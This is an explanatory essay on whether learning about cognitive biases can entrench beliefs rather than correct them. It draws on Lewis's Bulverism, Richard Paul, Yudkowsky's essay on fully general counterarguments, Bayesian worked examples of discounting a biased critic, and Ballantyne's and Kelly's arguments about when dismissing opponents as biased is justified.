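# How learning about cognitive biases can entrench beliefs instead of correcting them

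## What the claim says and the terms it uses

The claim, best known from an essay by the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that some people who learn about cognitive biases become more firmly attached to their mistakes. Cognitive biases are predictable ways in which human judgement goes wrong. Psychologists have identified dozens of them, and schools, universities and employers teach people about them in the hope that they will reason better. Somebody who learns that people cling to what they already believe can use the knowledge to check her own opinions, but she can also use it to accuse anyone who disagrees with her of bias. Since everyone is biased to some degree, she can nearly always find grounds for the accusation.

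In an invented example, a student thinks schools should ban phones because she is convinced that phones lower marks. In a psychology class she learns about confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Later she comes across a study of forty schools in which a ban made no difference to marks. She might ask herself whether she would be looking for flaws if the study had found what she hoped, then reread the two articles her view rests on and notice that neither compared schools with a ban to schools without one. Or she might look up the authors, find that one of them once wrote a newspaper column against bans, decide that they suffer from confirmation bias, and close the page.

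### Bias and debiasing

A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency in judgement that leads away from a stated standard of good reasoning. "Systematic" means that the errors mostly go in the same direction. A driver who nearly always underestimates journey times has a bias, which a passenger who knows about it can correct for, whereas a driver whose guesses are too long as often as too short is just inaccurate. One example from *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* is the sunk cost fallacy, in which people continue a fruitless project because they have already put money, time or effort into it. The standard may come from logic, probability theory or the person's own aims. In *A User's Guide to Debiasing*, Soll, Milkman and Payne (2015) count someone who repeatedly plans to eat healthily but gives in to snacks as a candidate for help with a bias, but not someone who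 plans to eat badly and does.

Many researchers use the word "bias" on its own more neutrally. *Critical Thinking Education and Debiasing* (Kenyon and Beaulac, 2014) defines it as a disposition to reach a certain kind of conclusion, or to stay with one, and treats whether the disposition produces error as a further question. Statistics gives a good reason to keep that question open. *What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) compares two ways of estimating from a small sample how common a disease is. The first uses the share of the sample that has the disease, so if none of five people tested has it, the estimate is zero. The second starts by assuming that every rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely and updates that assumption on the sample, which here gives an estimate of one in seven. The second method is biased because it pulls estimates towards one half. But the average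 squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance (how much estimates vary from sample to sample), and the pull towards one half usually removes more variance than it adds in squared bias. Averaged over all possible rates of the disease, the squared error for samples of five is about 0.024, against 0.033 for the unbiased method. So if the student shows that an author leans towards some conclusion, she has not yet shown that the author is wrong.

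Confirmation bias is seeking, reading or remembering evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Some authors call it "myside bias", which FORRT's glossary entry *Confirmation bias* lists as a related term. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, stresses that people do it unwittingly. A defence lawyer who presents only the evidence in her client's favour is building a one-sided case on purpose, whereas someone with confirmation bias does so while believing that she is just looking at the facts.

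The bias can affect how people search for evidence, interpret it and remember it. Simply Psychology's *Confirmation Bias* describes an experiment on searching by Snyder and Swann (1978), in which participants interviewed a person to find out whether that person was an extravert. They chose questions such as what the person would do to liven up a party, which draw extraverted-sounding answers from almost anybody. In a 1979 experiment on interpretation by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Each group rated the study it agreed with as well conducted and the other as flawed. To test memory, Snyder and Cantor (1979) gave participants a profile of a woman with both outgoing and reserved traits and asked how well she would suit a job. Those who considered her for a job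 selling property recalled more of the outgoing traits, and those who considered her for a job as a librarian recalled more of the reserved ones. The student with views on phones would show all three effects if she searched for "phones harm marks", looked for flaws only in the studies that contradicted her, and a month later remembered only the studies that agreed with her.

Hahn and Harris warn that "confirmation bias" now covers different things, and that searching for evidence one-sidedly should be judged by a different standard from misjudging evidence one already has. The warning also applies to lessons about bias, because a student might learn to search more widely but still interpret what she finds as she did before.

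Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, calls this wish a directional goal, as opposed to an accuracy goal, and argues that it works by influencing which memories and rules of thumb people draw on. People who want to believe that they will do well academically may recall their past successes more than their failures, and then conclude in good faith that the record supports them. They cannot believe just anything, because they have to put together a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. But they don't notice that with a different wish they might have justified the opposite conclusion. On this account, learning a new way to justify conclusions, such as "the authors are biased", can increase the number of beliefs a person is able to keep.

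Confirmation bias and motivated reasoning overlap, but confirmation bias can occur without a wish for a particular answer. In a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960, participants had to find the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 by proposing other triples and hearing whether each one fitted. They typically guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and tried triples that matched the guess. The rule was any three numbers in ascending order, so those tests could never expose the mistake. Simply Psychology reports that only 6 of 29 participants named the rule without first announcing a wrong one, though nobody had a stake in the answer. Oeberst and Imhoff (2023), in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, cite several such studies to support their view that motivation is not necessary. Whether the puzzle shows a defect in reasoning is disputed, because testing cases that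 one expects to fit is often sensible outside the laboratory. Still, the student may resist the phone study either because she wants the ban or because she has never thought of another hypothesis, and a lesson that helps with one of these might do nothing for the other.

Debiasing is any attempt to reduce a bias or its effects, by warning people, training them or changing the situation in which they judge. Soll and colleagues give the example of retirement savings. Many people start saving too late, partly because they think that investments grow in a straight line. A teacher can explain compound interest to them, or teach them the "rule of 72", in which dividing 72 by the annual interest rate gives the approximate number of years money takes to double (twelve years at 6%). An employer can instead show staff a graph of future wealth when they choose how much to save. Merely giving people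 a new fact does not count as debiasing, since they may have been reasoning well from the facts they had. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024) use the word more narrowly, for training, warnings and feedback, which require effort from the decision-maker. They class changes to the surroundings as "choice architecture". The worry about harm concerns lessons and warnings, because people can use them to accuse opponents of bias, which they cannot do with a well-placed graph.

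### Five things a lesson can do

The lesson could have several outcomes for the student. She may reason better, telling sound studies from flawed ones more accurately whatever their conclusions. She may not change at all. She may fall into selective dismissal, rejecting unwelcome evidence as biased while still accepting welcome evidence of the same quality. The lesson may cause entrenchment, making the belief it should have corrected stronger or harder to change. Or it may lead to blanket distrust, in which she doubts all evidence more, regardless of its quality or whether it supports her view.

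Writers on the subject easily confuse selective dismissal, which is how she treats evidence, with entrenchment, which is a strengthening of her belief. She could dismiss the phone study and be no surer about the ban than she was last week, or become surer without dismissing anything. Kenyon and Beaulac describe how people who tell themselves they have corrected for bias can come to hold their views more strongly, convinced that they have checked them for distortion. The bias blind spot (the tendency to rate oneself as less biased than other people) makes it easy to become convinced of this. Oeberst and Imhoff also list the discrediting of contrary information separately from the strengthening of belief after encountering it.

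Suppose an experimenter writes forty short research reports on phone bans and asks the student which she accepts. Twenty support her view and twenty go against it. In each group, ten are sound and ten have a serious flaw, such as having no comparison group. Before she reads them, the experimenter also asks how confident she is, from 0 to 100, that bans raise marks. The middle columns of this table show how many reports she accepts out of ten, and all the figures are invented.

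| | Sound, welcome | Sound, unwelcome | Flawed, welcome | Flawed, unwelcome | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 70 |
| Better reasoning | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 55 |
| No change | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 70 |
| Selective dismissal | 8 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 70 |
| Entrenchment | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 85 |
| Blanket distrust | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 55 |

A simpler experiment would not distinguish several of these rows. If the researchers used only flawed reports, blanket distrust would score best, with three wrongly accepted against four for better reasoning. If they used only unwelcome reports, they could not tell blanket distrust from selective dismissal, because the student accepts three sound reports and one flawed one in both cases. A drop in confidence is also hard to interpret, because the student might have reviewed her reasons and found them weak, or she might no longer trust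 anything. To detect selective dismissal, researchers need welcome and unwelcome evidence of matched quality. They also need to measure how the gap between her acceptance of the two changes, since some gap existed before the lesson and part of it may be reasonable if she has good grounds for her view.

Signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions under uncertainty, separates better reasoning from blanket distrust. As Hahn and Harris explain, it splits performance into discrimination ability (how well a person tells the two kinds of case apart) and a decision criterion (how much evidence she demands before she says yes). A clinic that refers more women for further tests after a mammogram will catch more cancers and raise more false alarms, without having become any better at reading the images. The student in the bottom row has also changed only her criterion, by demanding more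 evidence. On the standard index of discrimination, where zero is guessing, her judgement of the welcome reports scores 0.84 before the lesson, when she accepts eight sound reports and five flawed ones, and 0.84 after it, when she accepts five and two. Better reasoning raises the index to 1.68. Demanding more evidence would still be the right response if most published studies were flawed, or if believing a bad one did serious harm.

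To test for entrenchment, researchers would have to measure the belief itself. They would record a student's confidence in it before and after the lesson, with no new evidence in between. They would then present contrary evidence and compare how much the student's confidence changes with the change in someone who had no lesson. A rise in confidence after the lesson would still be ambiguous, because a student who rechecks good reasons may be justified in feeling surer, so the results are most informative when the researchers know the belief is false.

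A study that finds no change is evidence against the idea that learning about biases improves people's reasoning, but it is not evidence that the lesson makes their reasoning worse. If the researchers measured only one thing, though, the study may not rule out harm. In the table, entrenchment and "no change" have the same entries in every column except the last.

### How to read the studies

To say what a lesson caused, researchers need to know what the same people would have done without it. In an experiment with random assignment, chance decides who gets the lesson and who goes into a comparison group, so with enough people the groups differ only in the lesson and its effects. A correlational study measures traits or knowledge that people already have and how they vary with other things. If students who have taken psychology are quicker to accuse opponents of bias, the course may have made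 them so, or quarrelsome people may like psychology. Researchers often have to rely on correlational studies because they cannot randomly assign numeracy or years of schooling. An effect size, written d or g, is the difference between two groups in units of the spread of scores. If scores typically vary by 10 points around the average and the trained group is 3 points ahead, d is 0.3. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes of many studies into one estimate, generally giving more weight to the more precise ones.

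Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025) use all of these except the correlational design in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*. They found 54 randomised trials of teaching against biases, with 10,941 participants, and pooled 160 effects from 41 of them into an average of g = 0.26 in favour of the teaching (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student did better than about 60% of the untrained ones, where 50% would mean no effect. The interval excludes zero, but every study had an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning faults of design or reporting that could skew a result, and there was some risk that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. The estimate also covers only how often students committed biases on the tasks they were given, so a student who learned to avoid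 an error on a test but accused her opponents of it everywhere else could still count as a success.

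## Who has argued that knowledge of biases can do harm, and why

Writers were complaining about psychological explanations of other people's opinions long before psychologists had lists of cognitive biases. Those explanations came mostly from Freudians, who traced opinions to unconscious conflicts, and Marxists, who traced them to economic class. Teachers of reasoning later warned that lessons in good reasoning could make people reason worse.

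### Two forerunners

The British writer C. S. Lewis gave the name "Bulverism" to the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and going straight on to explain how he came to be wrong. He used it as the title of a 1941 essay, which he later expanded. A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) retells Lewis's story of the habit's imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver, who as a boy overhears his parents arguing. His father says, correctly, that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother answers that he only says so because he is a man. Ezekiel concludes that "refutation is no necessary part of argument".

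Lewis contrasted this with the proper way to treat a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a large bank balance. Nobody can find out whether he is right by studying his wish for it to be true. They have to check his sums, and if the sums are wrong, his wishes may then help to explain the mistake. Lewis also pointed out that both sides can accuse each other of hidden motives. A critic of Christianity can say that comfortable clergymen had every reason to promise poor workers a reward in heaven, and a Christian can reply that modern people have every reason to deny that anything eternal stands behind the morality they are rejecting. Neither remark helps anyone decide whether Christianity is true, and a critic who says that hidden motives discredit all beliefs has to include his own.

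The philosopher Karl Popper (1957) recalled in *Science* that he had met a similar problem in Vienna in 1919. His friends who admired the theories of Marx or Freud saw confirmation of them everywhere. They counted disagreement as further evidence, since they thought that people who rejected the theories were refusing to see the truth, either because it went against their class interest or because they had repressions that still needed analysis.

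Popper also knew the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained much behaviour by feelings of inferiority. When Popper described a child who didn't seem to fit the theory, Adler explained the case at once without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that he supposed it was now thousand-and-one-fold. He came to think that Adler's theory could explain any behaviour. If one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another dies trying to save the child, Adler could say that both felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place in photographs taken during an eclipse. If the photographs had shown no shift, they would have refuted the theory.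 Popper concluded that an observation supports a theory only if it could have contradicted the theory.

People can make accusations of bias that nothing could count against. If researchers studying phone bans cite many earlier studies, a hostile reader can say that they picked the ones they liked, and if they cite few, that they did not want to look. Research on confirmation bias does not have this fault, because an experiment such as Lord, Ross and Lepper's on the death penalty could have come out differently. The fault lies with a reader who uses the research to explain whatever her opponents do.

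### Richard Paul and the two senses of critical thinking

Lewis and Popper criticised the way people argued without blaming lessons in reasoning for it. Richard Paul, who taught critical thinking at Sonoma State University in California, did blame them. His article *Teaching Critical Thinking in the "Strong" Sense* appeared in Blair and Johnson's *Informal Logic Newsletter* (1982) in May 1982, though some library catalogues date it to 1984. Critical thinking was becoming compulsory for many students at the time. Paul (1984) reports in *Critical Thinking*, an article for schoolteachers, that the nineteen campuses of the California State University had begun requiring it for graduation about four years earlier.

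Paul described a typical course as opening with a talk on the damage that prejudice and propaganda do to society. Students then learned to tell arguments from other kinds of writing, pick out premises and conclusions, and look for fallacies one at a time. Paul called this teaching critical thinking in the "weak" sense, as a set of separate technical skills that a student can add to what she already knows without changing as a person or understanding her own mind any better.

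Paul thought that such courses went wrong because students reach university with a large stock of beliefs, many of them bound up with their sense of who they are, and most find it easy to question only the beliefs they have already rejected. He knew of no way to ensure that a student who learns to spot a dubious assumption in a passage she has no feelings about will automatically look for dubious assumptions in her own politics. He believed that the opposite was typical, and that students who arrived with strong prejudices became better at rationalising them and at putting opponents on the defensive. He compared them to religious believers who study apologetics (the defence of a faith by argument) and so acquire new ways to protect what they already believed. He predicted that their views would become entrenched, so that they would be less likely than before to give them up if they later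 met somebody who questioned them. This is a stronger claim than that students use their new skills on one side only.

Paul also saw a danger in students deciding that argument is all trickery and trusting feeling, intuition or faith instead. He hoped a course without the trickery would prevent this reaction too.

Critical thinking in the "strong" sense starts with examining one's own self-deception. Paul held that everyone has two views of the world, one they profess and one their actions imply, and that the two only partly agree. For example, a manager may say he hires purely on merit, though nearly everyone he has hired went to his old university. Paul thought that people have to find such contradictions in their own lives before they can become critical thinkers, and that practice on neutral examples gives them no reason to look.

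Students who learn critical thinking in the strong sense also treat an opponent's argument differently. In Paul's view, an argument is usually part of a network of beliefs, and the person making it can repair or replace it when someone objects, so a charge of fallacy almost never refutes a whole point of view. To judge a point of view, students have to reconstruct it as someone who holds it would, find the objections that people with rival views would raise, and see how well those objections can be answered. Paul called this ability to reason within more than one point of view "reciprocity", and he had his students practise it on political disputes they cared about.

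In the 1984 article, Paul also argued that people resist such lessons because they tend to identify with their ideas, so that disagreement feels like a threat, and because they take offence at the suggestion that they reason badly. They readily agree that critical thinking is needed, but "it is the others who need it". He illustrated this attitude with the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's interviews with children about foreigners. Maurice, aged eight, said that he would choose to be Swiss because he was born in Switzerland. He expected a French boy to choose France, because the boy was born there, and to say that the French were nicer than the Swiss. But when Piaget asked which of the two had answered best, Maurice said that he had, because Switzerland is always better. He had explained both boys' preferences by where they were born, yet saw no reason to doubt his own.

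Paul based his claim that ordinary courses do harm on his experience of teaching the subject every semester for seven years. He reported no measurements of students before and after a course and no comparison with students who had not taken one. He was also writing about fallacies and the analysis of arguments, not about cognitive biases, but his argument extends to biases easily enough, since a student can call out "confirmation bias" as readily as the name of a fallacy. Mitchell (2022), in *On the Invidious Distinction Between Weak and Strong Critical Thinking*, objects to the strong sense as a cure because a person may learn to see things as an opponent does for purely selfish reasons.

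### Yudkowsky's essay

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument about biases, without mentioning Paul, in his essay *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (April 2007, reprinted on the website Read the Sequences). It opens with a conversation about calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. Yudkowsky told his mother that when experts say they are 99% confident of something, it happens only about 70% of the time. Remembering whom he was talking to, he hastily added that she should apply this to herself too, not just to things she disagreed with. She replied, "This is great! I'm going to use it all the time!"

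He also describes a man who learned about overconfidence and soon afterwards announced that nobody can trust experts, because experiments have shown how often they are wrong. The man therefore preferred to assume that the future would resemble the past, and he built a long and shaky forecast on that assumption. The research was at least as good a reason to doubt this forecast, since he was also making predictions and had no expertise. But he thought of overconfidence much more readily when he wanted to answer other people than when he was judging his own conclusions.

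Yudkowsky then told him about disconfirmation bias, the tendency to spend more effort attacking unwelcome arguments than welcome ones, and about "sophisticated arguers", people whose intelligence makes them good at defending their mistakes. The next time Yudkowsky said something the man didn't like, the man accused him of being a sophisticated arguer, without naming any particular flaw in what he had said.

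Yudkowsky calls this kind of objection a "Fully General Counterargument". People can raise it against any conclusion, so it gives no information about any particular one. The charge of sophisticated arguing fits every intelligent opponent, and an opponent who answers it well seems to fit it even better. Suppose the charge seems to fit 95% of clever people who are wrong and 90% of clever people who are right. If the man first thought there was an even chance that Yudkowsky was wrong, finding that the charge fit should have raised his estimate only to about 51%. If it seemed to fit both groups equally often, his estimate should not have changed.

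In the essay Yudkowsky compares knowledge of biases to ammunition and says he has seen people "severely messed up" by it. He takes the metaphor from a 2006 study by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who predicted that people who know a lot about politics would treat political arguments less even-handedly because they have more ammunition against the ones they dislike. Yudkowsky extends this to knowledge of biases. He thinks having too much ammunition ready is one of the main ways people with agile minds end up with foolish beliefs, a condition the psychologist Keith Stanovich calls "dysrationalia". He suggests that giving such people a list of classic biases would not help them.

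He does not think that information is harmful in itself. Someone who always followed the rules of probability (a "true Bayesian") could never expect to be worse off for learning something that took no money or effort to get, because she could always act as if she hadn't learned it. This guarantee doesn't hold for real people, because a new fact may come to mind mainly when it suits them, so that they apply different standards to evidence depending on the conclusion it supports.

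His remedy is to change the order in which people learn about biases. In one talk, he began with the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, and representativeness, the habit of judging how likely something is by how typical it seems. Neither is much use as an accusation in a political argument. He then spent thirty minutes on confirmation bias, disconfirmation bias, sophisticated argument and other ways people protect their attitudes. He returned to this theme from as many directions as he could because people who became interested would go on to read about biases by themselves and might never hear the warning again. He now tries not to mention overconfidence to anyone before explaining these effects.

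The essay gives little reason to expect the remedy to work. Yudkowsky does not say how any audience behaved afterwards. The man who accused him of being a sophisticated arguer had just been taught about disconfirmation bias and sophisticated argument, two of the topics the remedy puts first. Yudkowsky partly concedes the point when he warns that even the idea of a sophisticated arguer can be "deadly" if it comes to mind too easily.

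His evidence for the harm is also thin. He reports what his mother said she was going to do, perhaps as a joke, but not what she did. The man who distrusted experts might have distrusted them anyway. At most these stories show selective dismissal, because Yudkowsky does not say how firmly either person held any belief before and after the lesson. Taber and Lodge did collect data, but on political knowledge, not knowledge of biases. Knowing a great deal about gun laws helps people object to an argument about gun laws, while knowing about biases helps them object to the person making the argument, and they may use that kind of objection more or less often. *Dangerous Knowledge*, a later wiki article by Nesov, Dixon-Luinenburg and colleagues, nevertheless states the conclusion as a general fact, saying that the ability to destroy arguments one doesn't already accept will make a more knowledgeable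 person "less able to change their views".

### The argument step by step

Paul and Yudkowsky share an argument that, applied to lessons about bias, goes roughly as follows:

1. Psychologists have described many biases, and a student learns about them.
2. For nearly any opponent, she can find a bias that seems to fit.
3. She looks for one more often when she dislikes a claim than when she likes it.
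4. When she finds one, she treats the claim as refuted.
5. So she rejects more unwelcome evidence than she used to, goes on accepting welcome evidence, and becomes surer of what she already believed.

Psychologists have described many biases, but how easily people can attribute one to an opponent is an empirical question. Researchers could test it by giving students a list of biases together with arguments known to be sound. They could also test whether students look for biases mainly behind claims they dislike. The death penalty experiment makes this plausible, but its participants were criticising the studies' methods and had not been taught about bias.

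Rejecting only unwelcome studies as biased can make someone nearly certain even when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose the student is 60% sure that phone bans raise marks, and she reads ten independent studies, each with an 80% chance of reaching the right answer. Five find that bans work and five find that they don't. The two groups cancel out, so she should still be 60% sure. If she instead rejects all five unwelcome studies because she thinks their authors are biased, each of the other five multiplies her odds by four (80 divided by 20), and she ends up 99.9% sure.

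However, only the changes caused by the lesson count as its effect. Without it, she might still have rejected one unwelcome study, perhaps because she thought the sample too small, and finished 86% sure. If the lesson leads her to reject four, she finishes 99.7% sure, and it has harmed her. If she would have rejected the same four with other excuses, the lesson has changed only the words she uses. If it makes her equally strict with studies she likes, so that she rejects one from each side, she is back at 60%, where she should be. Neither Paul nor Yudkowsky had the comparisons needed to distinguish these cases.

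Experiments can also show whether people who find a bias treat it as a refutation, but not whether they are wrong to do so. Lewis would have told the student to check the sums first. But she often lacks the time, data or training to check them, and then what she knows about the person who did the sums may be some of the best evidence she has.

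## When it is reasonable to discount an opinion because its holder is biased

People can try to persuade others with an argument or with testimony, which is just their word that something is true. Anyone with enough knowledge can check whether an argument's premises are true and its conclusion follows, and the result does not depend on who made the argument. A listener has little reason to believe testimony unless the speaker is likely to know the truth and to tell it. If a car salesman shows a buyer, with the figures in front of her, that his loan is cheaper than her bank's, his commission makes no difference to the sums. But if he tells her that the car has never been in an accident, she should take his commission into account.

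The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating the origin of a belief as settling whether it is true. Lewis's Bulverism is one form of it. The buyer commits the fallacy if she rejects the salesman's sums because of his commission, since she could find any error in the figures themselves. She can reasonably give little weight to his word about the accident, because he would probably say the same thing whether or not it was true. But it would be a fallacy to conclude from his bias that the car must have been in an accident. If his word is worthless as evidence, she should go back to what she thought before he spoke.

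Most research is partly argument and partly testimony. The student who reads the study of forty schools can check whether it compared schools with a phone ban to schools without one, but she has to take the authors' word that they recorded the marks correctly and did not leave out results they disliked. If one of them has written a column against bans, she may have reason to trust his word less, but his column doesn't change whether the study had a comparison group. Bias can also affect which arguments people hear. A lawyer looks for expert witnesses who will help her client, so a juror may reasonably suspect that other experts would have disagreed, even if every witness is honest.

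### How much to discount

Suppose the student is 80% sure that phone bans raise marks. A researcher she meets at a dinner tells her that they don't, but gives no reasons. If he is fair, he has a 90% chance of objecting to her claim if it is false and a 20% chance if it is true. If he is biased, he would object in either case. Before he speaks, she thinks there is a 30% chance that he is biased.

She can calculate her new level of confidence with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The easiest way to apply it is to imagine 1,000 such dinners. Her claim is true at 800 of them, and the critic is biased at 300, at the same rate whether her claim is true or false. The table shows how often he objects.

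| | Claim true | Claim false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased critic objects | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Fair critic objects | 112 | 126 | 238 |
| All objections | 352 | 186 | 538 |

The critic objects at 538 dinners, and the claim is true at 352 of those, so the student should now be 65% sure of the claim. If she had known that he was fair, only the 238 objections from fair critics would have mattered, and she would have dropped to 47%. She would have dropped only to 77% if she had thought there was an 80% chance that he was biased, and stayed at her original 80% if she had been certain of it.

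Discounting the critic can at most cancel the effect of his objection, so it can never take her above 80%. If he had not objected, she would have had reason to rise to 97%, however suspicious of him she had been beforehand, because in this example only a fair critic ever holds back. People often reason this way when a company publishes a study that makes its own product look bad.

### Discounting one side more than the other

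Suppose another guest says that bans do raise marks. This supporter mirrors the critic. If she is fair, she has a 90% chance of supporting the claim if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. If she is biased, she supports it either way. As long as the student thinks the two guests are equally likely to be biased, and their biases are independent, their remarks cancel out and the student stays at 80%, whether she trusts both guests or suspects both.

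If she takes the supporter to be fair and thinks there is an 80% chance that the critic is biased, her confidence rises to 94%. If she instead takes the critic to be fair and thinks there is an 80% chance that the supporter is biased, it falls to 51%. As with the ten phone studies, her belief becomes firmer only when she discounts one side more than the other. *Conservative Updating* presents a similar result in economic theory. In its 2021 model, people show confirmation bias when they hold on to their earlier opinion more tightly after unwelcome news than after welcome news.

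Unequal discounting can still be right. If the student has learned that the critic works for a phone manufacturer and that the supporter has nothing to gain, then 94% may be the correct answer. It is wrong if she suspects the critic more only because she disliked what he said. In an experiment reported by the UCI School of Social Ecology, an expert's political agreement with participants affected their trust more than twice as much as the expert's credentials did. Participants trusted a mechanical engineer who agreed with them about abortion as much as a medical doctor whose views they did not know, and the effect was equally strong among supporters and opponents of abortion rights. The experiment does not show whether participants thought the experts they distrusted were biased or just wrong.

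### Counting the same objection twice

The critic's objection is also evidence that he is biased. He was biased at 300 of the 538 dinners where he objected, so the student should raise her estimate of the chance that he is biased from 30% to 56%. This is reasonable. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, a 2019 paper, gives the example of somebody who announces that the Earth is flat. A listener should think it very slightly more likely that the Earth is flat, and should also think the speaker less reliable.

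She makes a mistake if she then uses the 56% to decide how much weight to give the same objection. If she goes back to her original 80% and repeats the calculation with a 56% chance of bias, she ends up 73% sure instead of 65%. She has counted the objection twice, once to lower her opinion of the critic and again, with less weight, to revise her opinion of phone bans. Hsiaw and Cheng, in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, call this "pre-screening" and argue that it explains why people who disagree about climate change or medicine often also disagree about which experts are credible. If she repeats the process, she will put the chance of bias at 79% and her confidence at 77%, and after enough rounds the objection will have no effect.

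She can use the 56% correctly by averaging. She should be 80% sure of her claim if the critic is biased and 47% sure if he is fair. Weighting these by 56% and 44% gives 65%, the same answer as the table. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) shows that this method is equivalent to applying Bayes' rule to the whole situation at once. She should also start from 56% the next time the critic speaks, if the topic is unrelated to phones.

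Outside the example, people make this mistake when they say that someone must be biased to deny something so obvious, so there is no need to listen to them.

### Ballantyne's argument

The example does not explain why the student started with a 30% chance of bias rather than 5% or 80%. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) asks what good reasons people can have for thinking that someone who disagrees with them is biased. One of his examples is the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who argued about politics with his colleague Robert Nozick for a long time. Putnam was patient and open-minded, but neither changed the other's view. Putnam decided that Nozick's emotions were preventing him from seeing certain things, and kept his own opinions.

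Ballantyne considers four ways to reach a conclusion like Putnam's. In the first, a person starts from her own belief. She might reason that she is right, so her opponent is wrong, and since he is as clever and well informed as she is, he must be biased. Ballantyne rejects this reasoning because anyone could use it against any opponent, even one who knows more, and so never have to change their mind. This resembles counting an objection twice, except that here the objection has no effect from the start.

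She might instead point to evidence so strong that anybody who has seen it ought to agree. Ballantyne accepts this argument against clever members of the Flat Earth Society who know about the photographs of Earth from space. But in most disputes people care about, neither side has evidence that strong.

The other two ways have wider uses. One is to show that the opponent is subject to something that tends to distort judgement. At a school music contest, you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man next to you thinks the opposite, but then you learn he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion because parents are rarely impartial about their children, and you could say so even if you had not heard either performance. But if the father were a professional contest judge, trained not to favour his own students, being a parent might not bias him much. So Ballantyne also requires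 people to look properly for anything that might counteract the bias. He doubts that they usually do, because they expect opponents to be biased and search for evidence of that.

The remaining way to conclude that the other side is biased is to reason from one's own objectivity. If one side must be biased, and I am not, then the other side must be. Ballantyne takes this argument from the philosopher Richard Fumerton, who wrote that he thought he had more self-knowledge than a great many other academics, and admitted that saying so might make him sound "like a bit of a jerk".

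Ballantyne objects to relying on these last two methods. He argues that a person who dismisses an opponent as biased needs good grounds for thinking that she is not biased in the same way. Otherwise, her reason for doubting the opponent is also a reason for doubting herself. He also argues that people are bad at making this comparison. They look for their own biases by introspection, which rarely finds any, but judge other people by their behaviour and by rough theories about human motives. This results in the bias blind spot. Someone who knows this cannot treat feeling objective as good evidence that she is objective.

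He compares her to a pilot flying a small aircraft above 10,000 feet, who knows that lack of oxygen at that height often impairs people's reasoning while leaving them feeling perfectly clear-headed. If she has just worked out how much fuel she has left, checking that the calculation still seems right to her doesn't make the answer trustworthy. She needs an oxygen detector. The physiologist J. S. Haldane and his colleagues tested the effect on themselves in a steel chamber at low air pressure. Onlookers let air back in when they saw that two of the men had turned blue and could hardly stand, and one of the men complained in the notes they were keeping that "some bastard has turned tap".

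Ballantyne's last premise is that few people have anything like an oxygen detector for bias. To correct a bias, people must know that it is affecting them, understand how it works, be able to control it and want to get rid of it. They often fail to meet at least one of these conditions, and even when they try to correct a bias, they usually can't tell whether they have succeeded. He concludes that people who know about this research are often not entitled to dismiss their opponents as biased, and so should be less sure of their controversial opinions than they might have thought. He makes exceptions for easy cases, such as Aksel's father or climate researchers paid by the oil industry.

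On Ballantyne's argument, one side of a dispute may still be much less biased than the other, but its members usually cannot know this. The student should therefore start out equally suspicious of the critic and the supporter unless she has learned something about them apart from their opinions. She should also ask where her 80% came from, which went unquestioned in the worked example. Bernáth and Tőzsér (2021) take this self-doubt further in *The biased nature of philosophical beliefs in the light of peer disagreement*. They argue that differences in evidence cannot explain why leading philosophers go on disagreeing, that bias must therefore be involved, and that almost everyone should be much less confident of many of their philosophical beliefs.

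Ballantyne leaves open whether people who have never heard of the psychological research are often reasonable in dismissing their opponents as biased. If they are, they lose that excuse once they learn about bias. A student who fully understood the research would accuse her opponents of bias less often than before.

### Kelly's defence of unequal scrutiny

The philosopher Thomas Kelly thinks that some unequal treatment of evidence is reasonable. His *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008) discusses the death penalty experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, which left both supporters and opponents surer of their views. Kelly points out that participants examined the study that challenged their view more closely than the one that supported it, rather than ignoring it, and that many of the faults they found were real.

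Kelly illustrates the difference with Cebes, a character in one of Plato's dialogues. Suppose Cebes is convinced that people do not have immortal souls, and Socrates gives him an argument that they do. In one version, Cebes reasons that the argument must contain a mistake because its conclusion is false, and he thinks no more about it. In the other, his conviction makes him examine the argument carefully, and he discovers that Socrates has used a word in two senses, which he would have missed if he had no opinion about souls. Kelly holds that Cebes is generally wrong to reject the argument in the first version and right to reject it in the second, because the double meaning is a flaw no matter who finds it or why they were looking.

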